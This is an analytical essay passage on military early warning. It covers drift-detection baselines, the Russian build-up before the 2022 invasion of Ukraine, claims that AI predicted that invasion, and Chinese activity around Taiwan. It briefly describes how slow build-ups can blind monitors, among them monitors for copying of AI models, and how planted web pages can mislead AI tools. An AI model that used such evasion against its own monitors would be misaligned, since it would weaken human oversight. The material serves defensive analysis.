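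One compromise is a longer memory. Doubling *n* halves the speed at which an attacker can move a running average, but also halves the speed at which the average follows real change. Another is to also keep a fixed reference, which shows how far the rolling baseline has moved. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a study of monitors that look for coordinated copying of AI models, reports that a slow build-up of activity cut one monitor's detection rate from 95% to 12%, and recommends keeping frozen baselines beside rolling ones.

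Using two references also helps because each misses different changes. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes a detector can't see even with unlimited data. A detector that compares two neighbouring periods of equal length misses any pattern that repeats with exactly that length. One that compares the latest period with a fixed reference misses such a pattern only when the pattern's average also matches the reference. Combining both comparisons leaves only the changes that both would miss.

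A detector's blind spots can be useful. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings from different periods. Comparing one-day periods produced alarms at weekends, when people use water differently, while comparing one-week periods mainly picked out the leak. A defender might likewise compare whole years to ignore an annual exercise. But the theory assumes unlimited data, and with four exercises a year, a gradual increase that is detectable in principle could still be too small to distinguish from chance.

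As the adversary's share of the data grows, Barreno and colleagues advise ignoring any data that may be tainted. For a military model, this would mean ignoring most of its data on the other army, including data on innocent changes. A less drastic option is to set one threshold independently of the data. If military planners believe an invasion would need at least 50,000 troops, the system could raise an alert at that number, whatever the average. In the 30-exercise campaign, the last ten exercises would set off alerts. The neighbour could not shift this threshold, but ten alerts over harmless exercises might still condition the people who receive them to dismiss later ones.

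## Russian exercises before the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In the year before, its army had massed near the border twice and held two large exercises with Belarus. American and British intelligence still concluded months ahead that a full-scale invasion was likely. French and German intelligence followed the same troop movements but, like many Ukrainian officials, doubted this almost until the invasion began.

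### A year of build-ups

In spring 2021 Russian troops gathered along Ukraine's borders and in Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014. Russia called this a surprise check of its forces. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) cites Ukrainian sources that put the number at up to 80,000. American intelligence suggested that Vladimir Putin might use a speech on 21 April to argue for military action. *The Phone Call* (Taipei Times, 2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, reports that President Joe Biden then rang Putin and proposed a summit, that the speech was milder than expected, and that a day later the Russian army announced its exercises were over. Some of the troops then went home.

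In September, Russia and Belarus held Zapad-2021, part of a series of exercises that rotates among Russia's four main military districts. After the exercise ended, some of the most important units stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition. Russian troops also began to gather near Ukraine again that month.

Another joint exercise in Belarus in February 2022 gave Russian troops a reason to be within reach of Kyiv. It was due to end on 20 February, but Belarus announced that day that the exercise would continue. Russia had also said that it was withdrawing some units from the border. Jim Hockenhull, the head of British defence intelligence, told journalists that he had seen no evidence of a withdrawal and that "Russia continues to build up military capabilities near Ukraine".

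| Period | Estimate of Russian troops | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Up to 80,000 near Ukraine | Ukrainian sources |
| September 2021 | Up to 200,000 in Zapad-2021 | Russia, in a figure that Gustafson and colleagues call grossly inflated |
| December 2021 | 70,000 near Ukraine, possibly rising to 175,000 | US officials |
| Early 2022 | More than 150,000 near Ukraine | Estonian foreign intelligence |

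These estimates may not all cover the same area or count the same kinds of troops, but they suggest that a simple count would have been a poor indicator for much of the period. The American figure for December was lower than the Ukrainian one for April, so a model whose baseline included the spring build-up might not have raised an alert before the new year. By early 2022 the total had reached 150,000, nearly twice the spring figure, which should have been enough to raise an alert. But if the baseline included Russia's own figure of 200,000 troops for Zapad-2021, the total would still have been smaller than that exercise.

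Like Israel's false alarm in the spring of 1973, the spring build-up is hard to label. It could have been a rehearsal, a threat or an attack that Putin postponed. The CIA never established when he decided to invade, although some of its analysts later thought he had most likely done so in the first half of 2020. Whatever its purpose, the build-up set a precedent in which the army massed, Putin got a summit with the American president, and the crisis passed.

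### Exercise, bluff or invasion

By late 2021, the main alternative explanation for Russia's military buildup was a bluff rather than an exercise. Intelligence agencies in Paris and Berlin thought Putin was trying to put pressure on Ukraine without invading. This possibility made the analysts' task harder, because a convincing bluff requires many of the same preparations as an attack.

The table lists the main signs that Gustafson and colleagues and Taipei Times describe. The judgements about what each sign could distinguish are inferences.

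| Sign | Likely in an exercise? | Likely in a bluff? |
|---|---|---|
| Many troops near the border | Yes | Yes |
| Units and ammunition left behind after an exercise | No | Yes |
| Support units able to sustain a campaign | In a large one | Yes, if the bluff is thorough |
| Blood and other medical supplies sent to the border | Rarely | Only if the bluffer expects observers to notice |
| Secret plans to capture and govern Kyiv | No | No |

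The units that stayed in Belarus were among the first things to worry British officials. An army normally takes its troops and ammunition home after an exercise, so the units' continued presence was good evidence against an ordinary exercise, but it did little to rule out a bluff. The movement of medical supplies, including blood, was more informative, and US officials treated it as a key indicator shortly before the invasion. A country that was bluffing could send blood too, but it would risk wasting a valuable supply, and signs that require such a sacrifice to fake deserve more weight.

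Russia's secret communications were the hardest evidence to explain as a bluff, because Russia did not intend anyone else to see them. None of the intercepted military messages mentioned an invasion, but some described actions that would have made little sense without one. Two people told the Guardian that some of the information probably came from the Main Operations Directorate, the part of the Russian general staff that drafts war plans. By early January 2022 the United States knew that Russia planned to attack from several directions, including Belarus, and to land troops at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv. It also knew that Russian officials were drawing up lists of Ukrainians to imprison or kill, and of others to put in charge.

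Even a detailed plan did not prove that Putin would use it, since general staffs also plan for wars they never fight. In December, the Americans and British had a reasonably clear picture of the plan but no firm evidence of a political decision to carry it out. The plan was persuasive mainly because Russia was moving troops and supplies into position and making political preparations consistent with it.

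Few of the Russians making those preparations knew what they were for, just as few of the Egyptians had in 1973. The CIA estimated that only a handful of non-military officials knew the details until very late. This secrecy made it less likely that a well-placed spy would learn the plan, and it made ordinary intercepts less revealing, but it could not conceal the preparations themselves. As one US official told the Guardian, "enough things had to happen that it was very difficult to hide".

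The condition of the troops in Belarus was misleading. Piotr Krawczyk, then head of Poland's foreign intelligence agency, recalled that they were mostly new recruits who lacked ammunition, fuel, leadership and training. His agency thought they were there to distract Ukraine from a limited attack in Donbas, the eastern region where Russian-backed forces had been fighting since 2014. Ukrainian planners also thought the northern force was a diversion, too small to surround and capture Kyiv. They concentrated on Donbas, and when the invasion began, Russia had about twelve times as many troops as Ukraine in the north.

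These observers were right that the force was too weak to take Kyiv, but they wrongly assumed that the Russian leadership knew this. Poland changed its assessment in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the same troops.

### Why the allies disagreed

The doubters thought Putin would not invade because they expected an invasion to fail. A Western intelligence service had obtained Russian estimates that only 10% of Ukrainians would fight. European officials thought that figure was far too low, but even 10% meant about four million opponents, more than the assembled force could handle. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his intelligence services had expected a conquest to have a "monstrous cost" and thought Russia had other options.

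French officials were right that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses. American and British officials predicted Putin's decision better than the French did, but they predicted the course of the war less accurately because they expected Russia to take Kyiv quickly. The European argument that Putin would not invade depended on him receiving accurate advice. Krawczyk had assumed that Russia's intelligence agencies would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome an invasion. Gustafson and colleagues think it more likely that the agencies confirmed what he already believed.

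A British official told the Guardian that the French and Germans started by asking why Putin would invade, while the British started by asking why he wouldn't. Different starting points could lead intelligence services to different conclusions from the same evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one service initially puts the chance of invasion at 20% and another at 1%, and both agree that the visible build-up is 20 times as likely if an invasion is coming as it is otherwise. After taking the build-up into account, the first service should put the chance at about 83% and the second at about 17%. The second might reasonably keep treating the build-up as a probable bluff.

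Stronger evidence should bring the two services' estimates closer together. If both see secret plans that are 50 times as likely to appear before an invasion as at other times, the first service's estimate rises to more than 99% and the second's to 91%. But if the second service can't check where the plans came from, and so treats them as only three times as likely, its estimate rises to just 38%.

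The allies seem to have had much of the same information before Russia invaded Ukraine, but they did not all have the same reasons to trust it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had not held back any decisive evidence from its allies. But one European foreign minister remembered the Americans asking allies to take their word for it, because they often concealed the origin of the most sensitive intelligence to protect its source. The same minister had believed American claims before the 2003 invasion of Iraq and told the US secretary of state so.

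Failed predictions of the date may have added to the doubts. US officials had thought an attack likely on 20 January, Biden told allies it could come on 16 February, and other sources expected it before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, later said that the Americans and British had been a "little more courageous" and had got the timing right after getting it wrong earlier. In a training set divided into weeks, each wrong date would count as a false alarm, even though the warning that Russia would invade was correct.

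There is less evidence that the exercises made European observers inattentive. French military intelligence later said it had understood the build-up well since Zapad-2021 but had been unsure when and how Russia would attack. It expected Russia to wait for better weather. The peaceful end of the spring build-up may have made a bluff seem more plausible, but officials who explained their doubts spoke mostly about Iraq and Putin's reasoning.

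The disagreement was also narrower in January than it later appeared. Kahl said late that month that Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to. Washington also thought Putin had not made a final decision, but it treated an invasion as likely enough to plan for. The difference was obvious by late February, when Kahl flew to Kyiv on the evening before the invasion and Polish intelligence had to help get him out. That same evening, allied intelligence persuaded the French military service that Russia would invade.

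Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had another reason to reject the warnings. He feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, allowing Russia to defeat Ukraine without invading. In the second week of February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a message in which the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus said his men would soon be in Kyiv. Zelensky saw this evidence but remained unconvinced, according to the Taipei Times.

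Other Ukrainians took precautions without his approval. Some military intelligence officers rented safe houses around Kyiv and withdrew large amounts of cash, pretending that this was part of a month-long training exercise. When the month ended without a war, they extended the exercise.

Accounts of all these decisions come mainly from interviews after the invasion, when officials had reason to exaggerate the strength of the evidence if they had been right and its weakness if they had been wrong. The written assessments from November 2021 to February 2022, with their stated probabilities, would show how much the services actually disagreed.

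### The claim that AI predicted the invasion

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, sells an AI platform called Guardian that looks for unusual activity in large amounts of data. In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion* (2023), its founder and chief executive, Anshu Roy, said that in late 2021 the platform picked out strategically important places where activity had changed. It then examined which important people were there and what they were buying, including local business transactions near Russian forces. The results suggested that people were preparing "for the long haul", and Rhombus warned of an invasion of Ukraine months before it happened.

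Stanley McChrystal, a retired American general who advises Rhombus, wrote that the company had predicted the invasion better than the US national security agencies, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*.

Later publications add little independent support. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) states only that Rhombus has "reportedly" tested AI for anticipating military aggression, citing an article by McChrystal and Roy. The brief mention by Balakrishnan and colleagues relies on a 2024 Associated Press report. None of these accounts reproduces the original forecast, so they don't show exactly what Rhombus predicted or when.

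"Late 2021" is too vague a date to support the claim that Rhombus did better than the government. American intelligence indicated in October 2021 that a major attack was likely, and the White House held high-level meetings about it. In December, The Washington Post saw intelligence briefings that described a possible offensive by 175,000 troops in early 2022. A confident forecast in August would have been remarkable, but by late December someone who had followed the news could have made a similar one.

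The kind of attack Rhombus predicted also matters, because by then many people thought Russia might seize more of Donbas, but far fewer expected it to march on Kyiv. The purchases that Roy describes don't show which kind was coming, since even troops staying near the border for months as a bluff would have needed supplies. The army that invaded had not prepared the logistics for an operation longer than four days.

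Predicting some kind of fighting in Ukraine would have been much easier than predicting its scale and timing. Conflict Forecast, an academic project that looks for patterns in six million news articles, estimates that about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one ending in the same country. Fighting in Donbas had never fully stopped, so a statistical model would probably have rated Ukraine as high-risk.

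Conflict Forecast also illustrates the danger of choosing predictions after the event. In April 2023 it detected a surge in discussion of military activity in Russian media. The Wagner mercenary group mutinied two months later, and one of the project's researchers said the surge might have been a sign of this. Perhaps it was, but Russia was fighting a major war, so readers could have linked the surge to many other events.

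The New Republic reports that Ambient, another Rhombus product, made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78%, were accurate. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were. If an attack happened in one week out of 1,000, as in the earlier example, a program that always predicted no attack would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every attack.

Rhombus has also won a $200 million contract from the US Air Force, which suggests that officials found its work promising. Some customers may have seen evidence that the public has not. To check the claim, outsiders would need the dated forecast, its probability and its definition of an invasion, as well as the company's other forecasts from that year, especially any from the spring build-up. Rhombus plausibly noticed unusual activity before the invasion, but there is no good public evidence that it outperformed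 American intelligence.

### Too visible to hide

The build-up was unusually public. Commercial satellite images, notably from the American company Maxar, and videos on social media let journalists and amateur researchers follow Russian units. This has encouraged the argument that a large army can no longer prepare for war unseen. In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) include commercial sensors among six technologies changing military deception. They also describe a trend towards "democratized battlespace awareness", meaning many more people can now see what armies are doing.

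In his interview with The National, McChrystal argued that better data puts decision-makers in a difficult position because they can no longer pretend an attack is unlikely when the indicators are there.

Events in February 2022 support part of this argument. Russia claimed to be withdrawing troops. Others could check this claim because it concerned where the troops were, and British intelligence publicly contradicted it before the invasion. Open sources also helped governments make their case by letting them show evidence to the public without exposing a secret source.

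But leaders in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv saw the same indicators and still thought a full-scale attack unlikely. Étienne de Poncins, then the French ambassador to Ukraine, told the Guardian that France had "all the same information about the troops at the border" but had differed over what Putin was thinking. More images of the troops would not have settled that question, and for some of the period Putin may not have made a final decision. Grabo wrote that once troops are in position, the order to attack usually needs to go out only a few hours ahead.

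Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that an AI model might use risk factors and troop locations to estimate the overall chance of a war, but would struggle to predict when it would begin. Leaders' intentions are hard to infer even from good classified intelligence, and people who intend to deceive are hard to represent in training data.

Visibility can even help a deceiver. Ryan and Singer summarise American military doctrine, which treats an enemy's sensors as a way to deliver a false story to its decision-makers. They also distinguish deception that makes one wrong answer attractive from deception that increases ambiguity. US officials thought the Russian deployments of late 2021 were meant to create uncertainty. For that purpose, the number of satellites photographing the tanks hardly mattered, as long as observers could still explain the deployments in more than one way.

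The American and British assessments show that outsiders can learn a good deal about intentions, but the best evidence for those assessments included intercepted communications. A model that used only commercial images and social media would have had to infer Russia's plans from their visible effects. It could have shown that an invasion was becoming possible and that an ordinary exercise was an increasingly poor explanation, but distinguishing an invasion from a bluff would have been much harder.

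Hiding 150,000 troops from commercial satellites is probably impractical, so a state planning a large attack gains more from giving observers a harmless explanation for what they see. Regular exercises provide one such explanation.

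## Chinese military activity around Taiwan

Chinese military aircraft fly near Taiwan on most days, and since August 2022 China has held at least six large exercises around the island. None has turned into an attack. Historians can judge the Egyptian and Russian exercises by the wars that followed, but nobody yet knows what, if anything, the Chinese activity is leading to.

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy, as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan's defence ministry publishes a daily count of the Chinese aircraft and ships it detects. These counts are an obvious source of training data for the warning models already in use there.

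### The zone and the line

An air defence identification zone is airspace in which a country wants to identify and track every aircraft for its security. Taiwan's zone is a buffer around its territorial airspace, so aircraft can enter the zone without entering that airspace. The zone includes the median line, which divides the Taiwan Strait in half. The American general Benjamin Davis Jr. drew the line in 1955 to keep Chinese and Taiwanese forces apart. China never formally accepted it, but no Chinese military aircraft crossed it until 1999, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Breaking the Barrier*.

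Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense began its regular reports in September 2020, so there is no comparable count for all of 2020. The table's figures for 2021 to 2024 come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, and the 2025 figure comes from the ministry's *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025). The 2026 figure comes from Ho and Morris (2026), who compiled the ministry's daily reports for the Asia Society, an American organisation.

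| Period | Flights into the zone | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 972 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 1,738 | 4.8 |
| 2023 | 1,703 | 4.7 |
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 2,002 | 7.9 |
| 1 January to 30 September 2025 | 3,003 | 11.0 |
| 1 January to 19 August 2026 | 1,257 | 5.4 |

The daily rate quadrupled between 2021 and 2025 and then halved, leaving it at twice the 2021 rate and slightly above the 2022 and 2023 rates.

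The yearly totals don't show a change in where the aircraft flew. Until mid-2022, most stayed in the far southwest of the zone, a long way from Taiwan. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded with its largest exercise there to date. More than 300 aircraft crossed the median line that month, and there were over 500 crossings by the end of the year. Taiwan counted 137 crossings each in October and November 2026, spread over about half the days of each month. Crossings used to be rare and might have meant something, but they are now too common to be much of a warning on their own.

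Both the flights and the ministry's reports on them have changed. In August 2022 the ministry began counting aircraft that stayed on China's side of the line, as well as ships. It added drones that September and balloons in December 2023. In January 2024 it stopped publishing each aircraft's type and flight path, and in September 2024 it restored approximate locations. A model that relied on reports of bombers would have lost that input in January 2024, even if China was still flying the same aircraft. The ministry still gives aircraft types in its press releases about larger patrols, but a model trained on those would learn about types mainly from busy days.

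The different counts are also easy to confuse. In November 2026 Taiwan detected 294 flights, of which 202 entered the zone. Combining zone entries from earlier years with total detections from later ones would therefore show a false increase of nearly half. *Less Politics, More Military* (Tang, 2025) gives 141 median-line crossings for January 2022, when crossings were still uncommon, but that figure probably covers all flights into the zone.

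### The large exercises

The table lists the large exercises since 2022, using details from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Tang, the defence ministry, and Ho and Morris.

| Date | Exercise | Occasion or scale |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | No widely used name | Pelosi's visit; at least four missiles passed over Taiwan |
| April 2023 | Joint Sword | Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor in California; over 130 aircraft entered the zone in three days |
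| May 2024 | Joint Sword-2024A | Inauguration of President Lai Ching-te; 82 aircraft entered the zone in two days |
| October 2024 | Joint Sword-2024B | Lai's National Day speech |
| April 2025 | Strait Thunder-2025A | Live fire off the Chinese province of Zhejiang |
| December 2025 | Justice Mission 2025 | Taiwan detected 207 flights in two days |

China also holds smaller "joint combat readiness patrols", in which aircraft and warships operate together. Taiwan counted three or four a month in 2025, five in October 2026 and four that November.

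China gave little public notice of Justice Mission. Its state news agency announced the drill at 7.31 a.m. on 29 December, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations*, and live firing followed the next day. A Taipei Times commentary (2026) called this a "cold start" and contrasted it with earlier drills, which had usually followed a longer period of political signals.

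In October 2026, as the usual season for large Chinese exercises approached, Taiwan was watching for another one (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan watching for large-scale PLA drills as peak season nears*, 2026). China had held an exercise after Lai's National Day speech two years earlier, but it responded to his speech on 10 October 2026 only with statements, and it announced no named exercise that month or the next. In November, however, Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said that a Chinese aircraft carrier group had been in the western Pacific practising how to keep other forces out of an area, which a model that counted only named exercises would have missed.

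Six exercises without an attack are also a short record. By the method applied earlier to Hamas's SIM cards, that record is consistent with a chance as high as 39% that the next exercise would be an attack. Few analysts would put the chance near that, but their confidence has to come from other evidence about China.

### Paparo's warning

In February 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a conference in Honolulu that the daily level of Chinese activity was becoming a problem for warning. He said it was very close to the point where "the fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning" (Taipei Times, 2025).

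Defense One's *China is rehearsing for war, Indo-Pacific commander says* reports Paparo's figures for China's summer exercise, which involved one brigade in 2021, six in 2022 and 42 in 2024. The 2024 exercise also included 150 naval vessels and 200 amphibious assault craft, whose crews practised breaching obstacles and moving on to fight in towns. Paparo called these drills rehearsals for forcing Taiwan to unify with the mainland.

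Growth that fast is hard to miss. A few months later Paparo called the Chinese build-up a "rapid boil", adapting the story of the boiling frog, and added "We notice quick change", according to The Washington Times (2025). A simple detector would probably also have raised an alert at 42 brigades. It would have more difficulty if a similar force gathered the next summer, because its data would then include an exercise of 42 brigades that ended peacefully.

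Paparo thought AI would be very effective at finding this kind of warning. It might be, if it combined troop movements with evidence that the exercises don't produce, but a model trained only on past summers would have no example of such a force going to war. His brigade figures are harder to check than the flight counts. He gave them in a speech that called for faster weapons purchases, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the emphasis but not to dismiss the numbers.

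On 26 March 2021, 20 Chinese aircraft entered Taiwan's air defense identification zone, the most on any day up to then. More than 20 entered on at least three days in November 2026, and none of those days led to a crisis.

### Preparing for less notice

Taiwan has changed its procedures so that its forces can respond before they know whether Chinese activity is only a drill. In January 2025 it revised its rules for dealing with Chinese military pressure, which now sort China's actions into low, medium and high intensity. Each level has a set response, ranging from routine crisis management to two stages of increased readiness. Whenever China announces a drill around the strait, or acts without announcing one, Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense opens a response centre and starts a readiness exercise in which troops take up tactical positions with live ammunition.

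In June 2026 Taiwan held five days of these readiness drills. They focused on the period just before a conflict and tested how quickly units could deploy after receiving orders (Chung, 2026, *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment*). Koo said the warning time for an attack was getting shorter. Taiwan's forces now base some drills on a scenario in which China suddenly turns a regular exercise into an attack, according to Hiru News' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening*.

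This approach makes Taiwan less dependent on a correct forecast than Israel was in 1973. It may also make repeated alerts easier to justify than Israel's Blue-White alert was that year, because Taiwan's troops at least get some training from them. But China can watch each response and learn how quickly Taiwanese units deploy and where they go.

### The fall in 2026

Ho and Morris counted all Chinese flights that Taiwan detected between 1 January and 19 August, whether or not they entered the zone. The total fell from 3,603 in 2025 to 1,763 in 2026. Days with no aircraft rose from 12 to 43, and days with more than 50 fell from eight to none. The share of flights that crossed the line or entered the zone stayed at 71.3%, so China flew less often but in much the same way.

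The table uses monthly totals from the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research group at George Mason University. The totals appear in the *Strait Snapshot* updates for February, April, May and June 2026 (Connell and Walberg, 2026) and for October and November 2026 (Connell, 2026).

| Month | Flights detected in 2025 | Flights detected in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 492 | 190 | −61% |
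| April | 546 | 229 | −58% |
| May | 458 | 274 | −40% |
| June | 499 | 208 | −58% |
| October | 318 | 232 | −27% |
| November | 402 | 294 | −27% |

The gap was narrower in October mainly because flights had already dropped by October 2025. The two-day Justice Mission exercise in December made the decline harder to see for a while. Without those two days, December 2025 averaged 9.6 flights a day, not far above the 2026 level.

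China could still send many aircraft at once. Taiwan detected 42 on 12 February 2026 and 49 on 2 November, the highest count of the year. The November peak did not coincide with any patrol that Taiwan announced, and the ministry did not describe any of the aircraft as crossing the median line.

Most public discussion of the decline in flights was about a much shorter gap. Taiwan detected no Chinese military aircraft from 27 February to 5 March, the longest pause since it began issuing reports, according to The Strategist's *China's air force has gone quiet around Taiwan* (2026). AP's *What to know about the falloff in China's military flights around Taiwan* (2026) counted seven aircraft in two weeks, compared with 92 in the same period a year earlier.

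The pause overlapped with the annual session of China's legislature. According to The Jakarta Post's *Sharp drop in Chinese military aircraft near Taiwan raises questions* (2026), the analyst Brian Hart said flights into the zone fall to zero or nearly zero around that time every year. But there were 92 flights in 2025, so the pattern does not hold every year. In *All Quiet in the Taiwan Strait?*, Reed, Walberg and colleagues treat 2025 as an exception and think the session and the spring holidays contributed to the lull, though such events rarely stop flights completely.

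Other explanations fit the details less well. China may have wanted to avoid tension before a visit by President Donald Trump, then planned for the end of March. But routine flights outside Taiwan's zone also paused, and China could have continued those without much diplomatic risk. ASPI's *Explaining the sudden lull in PLA flights near Taiwan* (2026) considered fuel saving the most likely cause, because war in the Middle East threatened oil supplies. Reed and colleagues object that China has large reserves and that its aircraft kept flying over the South China Sea and near Japan.

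ASPI, an Australian research institute, also thought it plausible that China was preparing for a major exercise, since quiet days had sometimes preceded earlier exercises. Reed and colleagues found little sign of the unusual naval and supply movements they would expect before one. A purge of senior officers is another possible cause. Connell and Walberg note in their March update that China had dismissed two vice-chairmen of its top military body in January and that its forces tend to be cautious at politically sensitive times. However, the large patrols of February came after the dismissals.

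Flights were down 58% in June, which a legislative session in March can't explain. K. Tristan Tang's explanation fits the longer decline better. He suggested to AP that the Chinese military was trying out new joint training for its air force, navy and possibly ground forces, away from Taiwan to make it harder for others to watch. Bloomberg's *China Sends Fewer Flights Near Taiwan in Sign of Training Shift* (2026) offers a similar reading. But a year earlier Tang had also used training to explain why flights were rising. Because training could explain a change in either direction, his account needs separate support, such as evidence that the same squadrons were now training somewhere else.

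A fall in activity also shifts a rolling baseline. Taiwan detected an average of 226 flights a month from January to October 2026, compared with about 470 a month in early 2025. A model trained only on 2026 data would treat a return to the earlier rate as a doubling and might raise an alert, while one that used early 2025 as a fixed reference would classify it as normal. November's 294 flights were the most in any month of 2026 but well below the early 2025 rate.

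This is the reverse of conditioning, because a lower baseline makes a false alarm more likely when ordinary flights resume. The quiet period can still mislead people, though. A Taiwanese security official suggested that China might be creating a false impression of a reduced threat so that the United States would reduce its support, according to The Washington Times (2026). Koo responded in March that "we cannot rely solely on a single symptom" and pointed out that Chinese warships were still active.

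Chinese flights fell sharply between the 2025 and 2026 periods that Ho and Morris compared, but detections of Chinese warships fell by only 5%, and those of other government vessels, mostly coast guard, rose from 183 to 457. From June, many of these vessels operated east of Taiwan, where they had not patrolled before. A model trained only on flights would have missed this increase and recorded a calmer year. But the increase in ships was much smaller than the decrease in flights, so China did not simply move the same pressure from air to sea.

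### What China might want from the flights

China times many of its large exercises to apply political pressure. It held them after Pelosi's visit, after a meeting between Taiwan's president and another House speaker, and after Lai's inauguration and National Day speech. It also seems to hold back when pressure could backfire. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counted 238 aircraft in Taiwan's air defense identification zone from December 2023 to February 2024, around Taiwan's presidential election, compared with 446 in the same months a year earlier.

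Politics explains the daily flights less well. Tang found record activity in January 2025, although there was no obvious provocation and Lai avoided cross-strait issues in his speeches. Aircraft crossed the line 31 times over the Lunar New Year holiday, up from 22 the year before. Tang concludes that the Chinese military flies there mainly because it needs the practice, including experience of facing Taiwanese pilots. China's defence ministry also calls the flights routine training, but it would say so whatever their purpose.

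The flights also wear out Taiwan's air force. By October 2020 Taiwan had flown nearly 3,000 sorties that year in response to Chinese aircraft, and its air force and navy had spent over NT$30 billion on interception and monitoring, equal to 8.7% of the defence budget. In March 2021 Taiwan stopped sending fighters to meet every flight and began tracking some with ground-based missiles instead. These effects are well documented, but they would occur whether or not China intended them, and halving the flights would be a strange choice if attrition were the main aim.

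The most important interpretation for a warning system is that China is deliberately conditioning observers to treat its activity as routine. The University of Navarra's *The Permanent Fog* (2026) argues that China wants to make blockade drills so frequent that the world "stops noticing until it is too late". This could be right, but the article infers the purpose from the pattern of activity and cites no Chinese order or plan. The flights would look much the same if China wanted only to train its forces or apply political pressure.

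Chinese interest in deception is easier to document. The Diplomat (2020) describes units that specialise in camouflage and warns that decoys, diversions and ruses could seriously hinder American and Taiwanese warning before an attack. Easton (2026), in *People's Republic of China Stratagems and Surprise Attacks*, argues that surprise and deception may shape how China prepares for an invasion. This evidence makes deliberate conditioning more plausible, but it doesn't connect any particular exercise or flight with an attempt to make Taiwan less alert.

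The most direct Chinese statement about creating a new normal came from the coast guard. On 4 July 2026, when one group of its ships relieved another east of Taiwan, it described their work as "normalized law-enforcement patrols". Ho and Morris think China wants others to accept its presence there as ordinary. But China apparently aims to establish a claim to legal authority over those waters, which requires other countries to notice the ships, so any loss of warning could be a side effect.

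The fall in flights is modest evidence against a plan to keep Taiwan's baseline high. An attacker who wanted 50 aircraft to look ordinary would have kept sending 50. China sent that many on eight days in early 2025 but on none in the same period of 2026. Irregular activity can also widen the range that a detector accepts, as it did in the network experiments, but daily counts covered a narrower range in 2026 than in 2025.

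There is also little sign that observers have lost interest. Taiwan has tightened its procedures, and when a single week passed without aircraft, analysts in several countries looked for an explanation. The activity has clearly made some individual signs less informative, but proving that China intended this would take more direct evidence, like the Egyptian officers' memoirs. Good evidence would include orders that defined a drill's success as Taiwan's failure to react, or expensive invasion preparations that China repeated with no benefit to training.

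### Preparations that would still stand out

An invasion would require many preparations that a daily flight or a two-day exercise does not. In *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (Culver, 2022), a retired CIA analyst estimates when some of them would begin.

| Time before an invasion | Expected preparation |
|---|---|
| At least a year | A surge in production of missiles and other munitions |
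| 6 to 12 months | A halt to releasing soldiers and officers from service |
| 3 to 6 months | A halt to most regular training, with maintenance on nearly all major equipment |
| At least 3 or 4 months | National mobilisation, including civilian ships, trains and trucks |

John Culver also expects field hospitals near ports and airfields, public blood drives, cancelled leave and fuel units with portable pipelines. Outside the military, China might restrict the movement of money, bring home assets held abroad and ration imported goods. He concludes that an invasion would stop being secret months before it began.

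A halt to regular training could look like the quiet weeks of early 2026, so a fall in flights might mean either a holiday or a navy and air force repairing their equipment before a war. The other items on the list help to distinguish the two. Reed and colleagues found no clear signs of preparation for a major operation during the lull, and warships probably could not keep up their normal patrols if most of them were under maintenance.

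Some of these signs can also be harmless. A leaked recording described an April 2022 mobilisation exercise in Guangdong province involving hundreds of thousands of people and almost 1,000 ships. Culver thinks such drills probably happen every year. A provincial mobilisation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, but China has not ordered a national one since 1979. The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 2* recommends looking for several signs at once, such as a large exercise outside the usual training areas while field hospitals, fuel and ammunition build up near ports.

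Not everyone expects months of warning. Lyle Goldstein, an analyst at the American think tank Defense Priorities, argued that China's ports are already full of suitable ships and that it could assemble invasion fleets "within days", according to *The red flags that will tell us when China's actually ready* (Defense Priorities, 2024). His argument does not refute Culver, because collecting ships is only one part of an invasion, but it suggests that China could skip or shorten some of the steps on Culver's list if it were willing to fight less well prepared. Taiwan's defence ministry doubts that China can yet mount an amphibious assault, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026).

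The same ministry report found that China's recent exercises around Taiwan have all centred on blockading the island. A blockade would need no landing force and far fewer hospitals than an invasion, so most of the signs on Culver's list might never appear. China could also present it as another exercise for the first day or two.

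## False records in the data that AI tools read

Taiwan's daily counts record real aircraft. An adversary can also add false records to a defender's data, which is usually much cheaper than flying aircraft or moving an army.

AI tools have widened the range of records worth faking. Military analysts now use chatbots that read news sites and written reports, so a planted web page could mislead an analyst, as an inflatable tank in a satellite image might. The best-documented false records, however, are of ship positions.

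### Warships that were somewhere else

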